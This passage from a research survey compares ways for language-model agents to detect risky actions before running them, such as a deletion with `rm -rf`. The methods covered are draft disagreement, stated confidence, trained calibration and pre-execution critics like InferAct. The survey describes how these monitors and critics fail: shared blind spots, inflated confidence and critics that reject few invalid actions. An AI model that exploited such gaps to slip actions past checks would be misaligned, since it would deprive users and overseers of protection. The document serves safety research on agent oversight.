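The study provides only indirect evidence about disagreement between drafts because it did not test it. Its 14 uncertainty scores came from the token probabilities of the step the agent had already written, in some cases with a few extra scoring passes. The researchers excluded sampling-based scores because those require several generations at every step.

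The scores helped to identify failing runs, but they barely identified the steps at which help was useful. When the help was advice based on past failures, the best score for finding those steps was P(True), the probability that the model assigns to its own output being correct. Within a failed run, its median rank correlation with the benefit of helping was only 0.15, where 1 would mean that both ranked the steps in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. P(True) was also one of the weakest scores for detecting failing runs with Gemma. A score that predicts failure well may therefore be a poor guide to when an agent should pause for help.

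Finding the agent's first mistake did not identify the best time to help either. In runs that help could rescue, the first step judged to be wrong was typically in the last third of the run, but help was most useful in the middle. This matters less for a check before a deletion, which is meant to prevent a particular harmful action even if the task then fails.

The scores also did not show which kind of help to give. A program that chose the kind with the highest estimated benefit at each step did no better than one that always gave advice based on past failures. None of the four kinds involved asking the user, so the study doesn't show whether uncertainty scores can identify an ambiguous request.

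Helping at the wrong time did harm, as the random interventions in successful runs showed. Helping once in every run, at a step chosen from training data, lowered Qwen's success on AppWorld by 9.9 percentage points.

The researchers therefore trained a program, VoS, to decide when to help. It learns from the replayed runs how all 14 scores together relate to the measured benefit of helping. In a new run, it estimates the benefit at each step and gives help only if the estimate reaches a threshold.

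The threshold limits how often VoS interferes with successful runs. Suppose the training data contain 200 successful runs and the limit is 10%. The program finds the highest estimated benefit at any step of each run, then sets the threshold so that only 20 of the 200 runs would receive help. The researchers chose the limit, between 5% and 30%, that gave the best results on the training runs. The share of new successful runs that receive help may exceed this limit.

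VoS was tested both during a run and after it, when a program can return to an earlier step and try again. The tests covered two agents and three benchmarks, for 12 settings in total. VoS improved the score in all of them, by an average of 7.8 points, and beat the strongest of five existing methods in 11.

Much of that average comes from Qwen on ALFWorld, where it gained 25.9 and 18.6 points, while the other ten settings gained an average of 4.9. On AppWorld, Qwen gained only about one point. Returning to an earlier step also requires the environment to undo the agent's actions, which is impossible after a deletion without a backup.

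A developer could add draft disagreement to the scores that VoS uses and learn when that disagreement signals that help would be worthwhile. Producing the training data would take a lot of computation, because VoS needs replayed runs for each agent, type of task and kind of help. The developer would also have to draw several drafts at every recorded step, and the researchers left such scores out because of this extra sampling.

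## Comparison with verbalized confidence and a single critique pass

Drawing five drafts takes roughly five times as much compute as drawing one. Verbalized confidence and a critique pass each need only one draft, so a developer needs to know whether either would work as well as comparing five.

Suppose the model drafts `rm -rf /var/cache/reports`. Draft disagreement depends on what else the model might have written from the same prompt. Verbalized confidence is a number the model gives for how confident it is, such as 90%. A critique is about the command itself, and might point out that a directory called "reports" could hold files that somebody wants.

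| Signal | What it measures | Extra model calls per action | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft disagreement | The spread of the model's choices | Four, for five drafts | Repeated queries with some randomness | All the drafts share the mistake |
| Verbalized confidence | The model's report about itself | None if the model writes it with the action, otherwise one | Text output | The number stays high when the action is wrong |
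| Critique pass | The content of one draft | One | Text output | The critic accepts a plausible mistake or objects to a sound action |

*Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on agents that click on screen elements, describes the usual trade-off. Agreement among samples and token probabilities often track performance better than stated confidence, but they require repeated sampling, access to probabilities or calibration data. Stated confidence works with any model but tends to be too high. However, the two main comparisons of agreement and stated confidence in agents have conflicting results.

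### Two conflicting comparisons

Mehta compared the two signals on 100 HotpotQA questions, with five runs per question. After each run, Mehta used one more call to have the model rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROC for predicting a wrong answer, and its last column shows the result of combining both signals by logistic regression.

| Model | Agreement | Stated confidence | Both |
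|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 | 0.701 |

Stated confidence predicted errors at close to chance for all three models, and adding it to agreement did not improve the predictions. Mehta suggests that agreement already contains any useful information in the ratings, but the sample is too small to establish this. If each model was wrong on about 20 of the 100 questions, in line with its overall accuracy, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.07. Claude's gap of 0.13 could be due to chance, while Llama's gap of 0.26 probably is not. With so few errors, adding a second useful signal can also make a regression's predictions worse, because there is another weight to estimate.

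Ma and colleagues found that stated confidence worked much better. After each of ten runs, their models answered Yes or No to whether the run had succeeded and gave a probability. The table compares the AUROC of these ratings with that of three measures of agreement, averaged over the three models.

| Environment | Stated confidence | GraphACM | Agreement of arguments, step by step | Number of distinct sequences |
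|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.857 | 0.930 | 0.745 | 0.754 |
| AppWorld | 0.797 | 0.831 | 0.804 | 0.504 |
| WebShop | 0.653 | 0.673 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Overall | 0.769 | 0.811 | 0.729 | 0.632 |

On average, stated confidence beat all six earlier consistency measures. GraphACM beat stated confidence in eight of the nine combinations of model and environment, but its lead is not certain because the 95% intervals for average AUROC overlap slightly (0.79 to 0.84 for GraphACM and 0.74 to 0.80 for stated confidence).

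The two studies conflict partly because they measured agreement differently. Mehta's count of distinct sequences works poorly on long tasks, so the earlier measures that Ma and colleagues compared with stated confidence were weaker baselines.

But the ratings themselves were also better, and hindsight may be one reason. Failed ALFWorld tasks usually ran close to the 50-step limit, so a model that rates its run afterwards often has evidence that it ran out of steps. A wrong HotpotQA answer provides no similar evidence of failure. The low result for WebShop fits this explanation, since an agent can buy the wrong product without any visible sign of error.

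The studies also worded the question differently and collected different numbers of ratings. Averaging ten ratings would remove more noise than averaging five, but neither paper explains how it combined the ratings for a task. No model appears in both studies, and the studies defined failure differently. Mehta predicted whether the most common answer was wrong, while Ma and colleagues predicted whether fewer than half of the runs succeeded. No single one of these differences can be identified as the cause.

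Both studies asked for confidence after the run, when a deletion would already have happened, so neither result shows how well a model can rate an action before executing it.

### Confidence stated during the run

Lin and colleagues tested ratings that an agent could use while it works. At each step, the model wrote one number for its confidence in the current action and another for the chance that the whole task would succeed. This adds only a little text to each response.

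The forecast for the whole task was compared with a simple baseline that predicts success only from the number of steps so far. Another score was the product of the confidence ratings of all actions up to that point. The table gives the AUROC of each score across all steps.

| Task and model | Forecast for the task | Product of action ratings | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
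| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA, the forecast was slightly better than counting steps, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On ALFWorld, counting steps worked far better, because failing runs tend to continue until they reach the step limit. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing because they tended to be higher in runs that failed.

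The forecasts also drifted upward relative to the actual success rate as runs went on. In the ALFWorld runs, Qwen's forecasts were 12 percentage points below the actual rate over the first ten steps but 42 points above it over the last ten. An average over the whole run would hide much of this change because the early and late errors partly cancel out.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also overconfident, although it answered more of the HotpotQA questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (71.7% versus 65.7%). Its forecasts were 25 points too high early in the runs and 61 points too high late, though the late figure comes from only 13 ratings. The forecasts still ranked successes and failures better than step count, which was no better than guessing on these short runs.

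Fitting the forecasts to labelled runs corrected their average level but did not improve the ranking. For Llama, the corrected forecast was close to the average success rate at every step, which made it nearly perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to pause.

In ALFWorld, Ma and colleagues' after-the-fact ratings had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.89, compared with the 0.29 and 0.53 for forecasts made during the run. Hindsight may explain the gap, but Ma and colleagues also used larger models and predicted success over ten runs instead of one.

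The ratings for single actions are more relevant to a check before execution. Lin and colleagues counted an action as an error if it lengthened the remaining plan to the goal, as worked out by ALFWorld's built-in planner. Qwen's stated confidence in its first erroneous action averaged 0.86, and Llama's averaged 0.84. Based on the paper's other figures, Llama's average over all steps was also roughly 0.84, so its confidence hardly changed when it was about to make a mistake.

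Lin and colleagues did not sample several drafts of each action, so their results do not show that disagreement would have caught these errors. The results show only that an operator should test a model's untrained ratings on the task before relying on them.

### Training a model to state its chances

Since the ratings are so weak, researchers have tried to train better ones. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B to write, with each action, the chance that the whole task would succeed. The main reward for a rating c, on a scale from 0 to 1, was

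1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The agent's rating does not affect the middle term, so the agent gets the highest expected reward by reporting c = p. Always reporting high confidence would lower the reward on tasks that fail.

Hathidara first trained the agent on recorded runs and tested it on other runs in ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. The AUROC rose substantially in all three. But longer runs are more likely to fail, so Hathidara also built a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The last column gives the AUROC of the trained ratings after removing what these two features could explain.

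| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length only | After training, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The simple predictor beat the trained ratings in two of the three environments. The ratings still contained some additional information, since the untrained model's adjusted AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.53.

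Hathidara trained an agent as it carried out ALFWorld tasks. Four versions of the reward raised the AUROC over the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10, while rewarding only the format of the ratings raised it by 0.02. The agent mainly learned to recognise tasks it would probably fail. It was less successful at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is closer to what an agent needs when deciding whether to take its next action.

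Training on recorded runs may also make draft disagreement less useful. It reduced the average entropy of the agent's tokens roughly sixfold, and that entropy then predicted failure worse than guessing in TextWorld and WebShop. An agent whose token probabilities are that concentrated would presumably write more similar drafts. Another part of the reward encouraged the agent to copy the recorded action, which may have caused the drop in entropy. Hathidara did not compare the trained ratings with agreement among samples, so it is unclear which would have worked better.

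### An attempt to distil agreement into one number

If sampling gives a better signal but takes too much compute, a developer could try to train the model to state in a single response how consistent ten sampled answers would have been. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes an attempt to do this with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli then trained it to give an answer with a confidence level, from 5% if none of the ten earlier answers had been correct to 95% if all ten had been.

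Cacioli's preregistered experiment failed. It used only questions on which the most common answer was right, so almost all the training examples had high confidence and the model never learned when to report doubt. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the original plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 for the entropy of the answer's first token. A control model trained on randomly shuffled confidence levels reached 0.501. But accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, and the model almost always reported either 5% or 95% confidence. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it reported 5% and 77% of the time when it reported 95%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions not in the training data, the AUROC was 0.616.

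Cacioli compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples, and says that the training lost about 22.5% of the signal. The 0.999 appears to be circular, because Cacioli explains it by the number of correct samples, which can't be counted without the answer key. Predicting whether one answer is right from how many of ten other answers were right is nearly the same as looking up the result. This count also differs from agreement, since a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an agreement share of 1 but no correct samples.

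An agent has no answer key before it acts, so the 0.999 does not measure how well draft agreement would work. The paper gives no AUROC for agreement computed without the key, and it is unclear what the supposed loss of 22.5% means.

Training on counts of correct samples may have been more useful, however, because it taught the model to report low confidence in consistent errors, whereas agreement shares would have taught it to report high confidence. The experiment is better understood as training on labelled outcomes than as distilling self-consistency. A developer who copied it for an agent would need to know whether each sampled action was right.

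### Critique before a consequential action

A critique pass differs from both other signals because it examines the proposed action. Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, describe an early system of this kind, called InferAct. It works as follows:

1. A developer lists the critical actions, such as clicking "Buy Now".
2. When the agent proposes one of them, a model call infers from the agent's actions and their results which task it seems to be doing.
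3. Another call compares the inferred task with the user's request.
4. If they do not match, the system alerts the user before the agent acts.

In one example, a user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches and the agent selected a custom size. InferAct detected the mismatch before the purchase. When an action could come in the middle of a task, InferAct makes another call to check whether the agent is on the right track.

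The agent in the tests ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers tried three models as the detector: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for actions that needed an alert and the F1 score for actions that did not. The table gives the average over the three detectors.

| Method | WebShop | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critique | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
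| Majority of five critiques | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probability of the verdict "False" | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Stated probability for each step, multiplied | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| InferAct, using probabilities | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The second method, which the paper calls self-consistency, asks the detector for five verdicts on the same run and takes the majority. It does not measure disagreement among draft actions, so the study does not compare critique with sampling several plans. The results suggest that repeating a critique adds little, because the majority of five did worse than one critique in two of the three environments.

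A single critique also did worse than stated probabilities for each step, though only slightly on HotpotQA. The comparison somewhat favours methods that produce a score, because the researchers could tune thresholds for at least some of them on separate examples, while the single critique gave only a verdict of correct or incorrect.

InferAct still raised many false alarms. Judging from the reported figures, about 44% of its alerts on the household tasks were justified when GPT-4 Turbo was the detector, compared with 32% for the single critique. In one case, the agent had correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, but GPT-4 Turbo flagged the run on the grounds that the apple might have needed slicing first. These models are old, so the figures are mainly useful as a record of where the approach started.

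### Newer critics for computer use

Some recent critics are trained specifically for agents that operate websites, phones and desktop programs. *GAIA* (2026) describes a critic trained on actions labelled right or wrong, which checks each proposed action before execution. *OS-Oracle* (2025) describes a critic with seven billion parameters. If this critic rejects an action, the agent writes another, for up to three attempts. After that the agent goes ahead, so the procedure is meant to improve the action but does not guarantee a pause. The paper also shows cases where GPT-4o, acting as the critic, misdescribed what was on the screen.

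A critic that rarely interrupts can miss most mistakes. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests a critic on OS-Critic-Bench, where people labelled proposed actions as valid or invalid. The critic wrongly rejected only 1.9% of valid actions, and 89.7% of its rejections were correct. Its overall F1 score was 71.4%. If valid actions are the positive class for that score, these three figures imply that the critic rejected only about 18% of invalid actions. Rejecting so few actions avoids disrupting a working agent, but the critic would be a poor safeguard for deletions.

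Critics also have to judge an action without seeing its result. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) compares a critic that sees only the current screen with one that also sees the screen after the action. On 200 sampled steps, the first critic's agreement score with expert annotators was 88.7 and the second's was 90.6. The two critics answered slightly different questions, and a gap of this size could be due to chance, so seeing the result may have helped little here.

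*VisCritic* (2026) nevertheless recommends checking after execution by default, because the critic can then compare real screenshots instead of relying on a predicted one. This makes sense when the agent can go back a page or undo an edit. But if the action deletes something that has no backup, the check has to come first, even if it is less accurate.

### Unanimous errors and shared blind spots

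A critique can catch a mistake that all the drafts share, because it does not need them to differ. Suppose all five drafts in the disk clean-up are `rm -rf /var/cache/reports`. Their spread is zero, so an agent that relies on disagreement deletes the directory. If the model is instead prompted to check what the command would destroy and whether anyone could restore it, it may notice the word "reports", which it did not consider when looking for a way to free space.

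Tan and colleagues' tests give some support for this. Asking a model whether its own answer was true detected consistent errors somewhat better than guessing, while semantic entropy did not. But the tests used factual questions, not actions.

A critic from the same model may miss an error because it has the same weights and often the same prompt. If the model learned in training that anything under `/var/cache` is safe to delete, it may apply that rule both when writing a command and when reviewing it. The critic also lacks any fact that the prompt leaves out, such as what the directory contains, though it could recommend looking inside.

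The critic is also more likely to repeat the mistake if it reads the agent's reasoning. An explanation that ends with "the cache can be rebuilt" gives the critic a reason to approve the deletion. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) withholds the agent's reasoning from its critic and shows it only the user's request, the screenshots and the list of actions. That critic judges completed runs, but a developer could restrict a check before execution in the same way. This removes one cause of shared error, though the agent and critic still share their training if they use the same model.

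Another option is to check the action against the environment instead of relying on a model's judgment of it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a gate that refuses an ill-formed command before it has any effect, such as a command with a flag that the installed version of the program does not support. But the gate would let `rm -rf /var/cache/reports` through because it is a valid command.

### When to combine critique with sampling

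The obvious way to save model calls is to run a critique only when the drafts differ. If the agent would otherwise pause at every disagreement, the critique can only reduce the number of pauses, so it can't make the agent safer. It also never runs when all the drafts make the same mistake, which is where it could help most.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 deletions. Its five drafts agree on 80, of which 6 are wrong, and differ on the other 20, of which 8 are wrong. Suppose also that a critic objects to half of the wrong deletions and a tenth of the right ones. The table gives the expected results for four rules.

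| Rule | Model calls | Pauses | Wrong deletions stopped, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft, always critique, pause if the critic objects | 200 | 16 | 7 |
| Five drafts, pause if they differ | 500 | 20 | 8 |
| Five drafts, critique if they differ, pause if the critic objects | 520 | 5 | 4 |
| Five drafts, pause if they differ, critique if they agree, pause if the critic objects | 580 | 30 | 11 |

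Critiquing only split decisions stops half as many mistakes as pausing at every split. This approach suits an agent whose mistakes do little harm and whose user dislikes interruptions. Critiquing the unanimous drafts stops the most mistakes but causes the most pauses.

That result assumes the critic catches unanimous errors as often as other errors, which is optimistic for a critic from the same model. If it caught only one of the six unanimous errors instead of three, the last rule would stop nine wrong deletions. That is one more than the agent would stop by pausing at every split, and it would take 80 more calls and about eight more pauses. A critic from a different model would be more likely to justify the extra calls and pauses.

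These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. No published study appears to have compared disagreement among drafts, stated confidence and critique on the same actions before the agent carried them out.

### Showing the critic all the drafts

A critic can compare several drafts instead of reviewing one. In an optional step of *VisCritic*, the agent writes several candidate actions, another model predicts the screen each would produce, and the critic chooses the action with the best predicted result. CATTS, Lee and colleagues' web-agent method, similarly makes an extra call to choose among drafts when they are split.

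The critic can use differences between drafts to choose what to check. If three drafts delete the cache and two measure disk use first, the critic can check whether the agent has enough information to delete anything yet. With a single draft that deletes the cache, the critic would have to generate the alternative itself.

The critic may simply follow the majority, as the model copies in Feng and colleagues' experiments sometimes did. A developer could reduce this risk by showing the critic one draft from each group, in random order and without the number of votes. When all the drafts agree, though, the critic sees only one, and the procedure becomes an ordinary critique.

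A combination should also be able to stop the agent. If every draft would delete the reports, choosing the best one would still delete them, so the critic needs an option such as "none of these", like the extra option in KnowNo.

### Detecting a mistake and correcting it

Some combinations respond to a warning by replacing the action instead of pausing. They need a good replacement as well as a good warning. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, separates the two with a formula. Let g be the share of actions that the signal flags, e the share of flagged actions that are wrong, r the chance that a replacement fixes a wrong action, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. The change in accuracy is

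g × (e × r − (1 − e) × h).

For the 20 split deletions above, g is 0.2 and e is 0.4. If replacement fixes half of the wrong actions and spoils a tenth of the right ones, accuracy rises by 2.8 percentage points. If it fixes none of the wrong actions and still spoils a tenth of the right ones, accuracy falls by 1.2 points. Accuracy cannot rise unless replacement fixes some mistakes, however well the signal detects errors.

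Sethi found that agreement among an agent's answers predicted success almost perfectly, but resampling when agreement was low did not improve the results. In the household simulation MiniHouse, an agent built on Qwen 2.5 3B proposed an action, then answered three reworded versions of the prompt. If fewer than half of those answers repeated the action, the agent replaced it with a new sample. Over 30 tasks, the average agreement predicted success with an AUROC of 0.990, but the agent succeeded on exactly the same 11 tasks as with a single draft. In a larger test of 90 attempts, the outcomes were again identical, and the agent used 4.3 times as many calls. Resampling evidently didn't help because the agent lacked the knowledge needed for the failed tasks.

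With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a more capable model, the agent solved 52 of 60 MiniHouse tasks using single drafts and 54 or 55 using three methods that relied on agreement to decide whether to replace an action. These methods replaced only 1% to 4% of actions. With TrACE, Sethi's adaptive voting method, the agent solved 56. Every task gained with the three methods was also gained with sampling and voting, so the results do not show that the replacement step added anything. Sethi ran each task only once with each method.

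On 60 mathematics problems, none of the three methods replaced an answer, so comparing their accuracy with that of a single draft could not show whether replacement works. Sethi recommends reporting how often a method intervenes alongside its effect on accuracy, because accuracy alone cannot distinguish a method that never intervenes from one that intervenes without success.

The same study compared five scores on the 60 single-draft answers to these problems. Average token probability had the highest AUROC, 0.82, while agreement with three new samples reached 0.75. But only four of the 60 answers were wrong, and every confidence interval included 0.5, so the ranking means very little.

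Four errors are also too few to show that replacement improves accuracy. If a method fixed all four and introduced no new ones, the probability of all four changes going in the same direction by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, above the usual limit of 0.05. Six such changes would be enough, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ is about 0.03. If 2% of an agent's deletions are wrong, a test would need about 300 deletions to contain six errors, and the method would have to correct all six.
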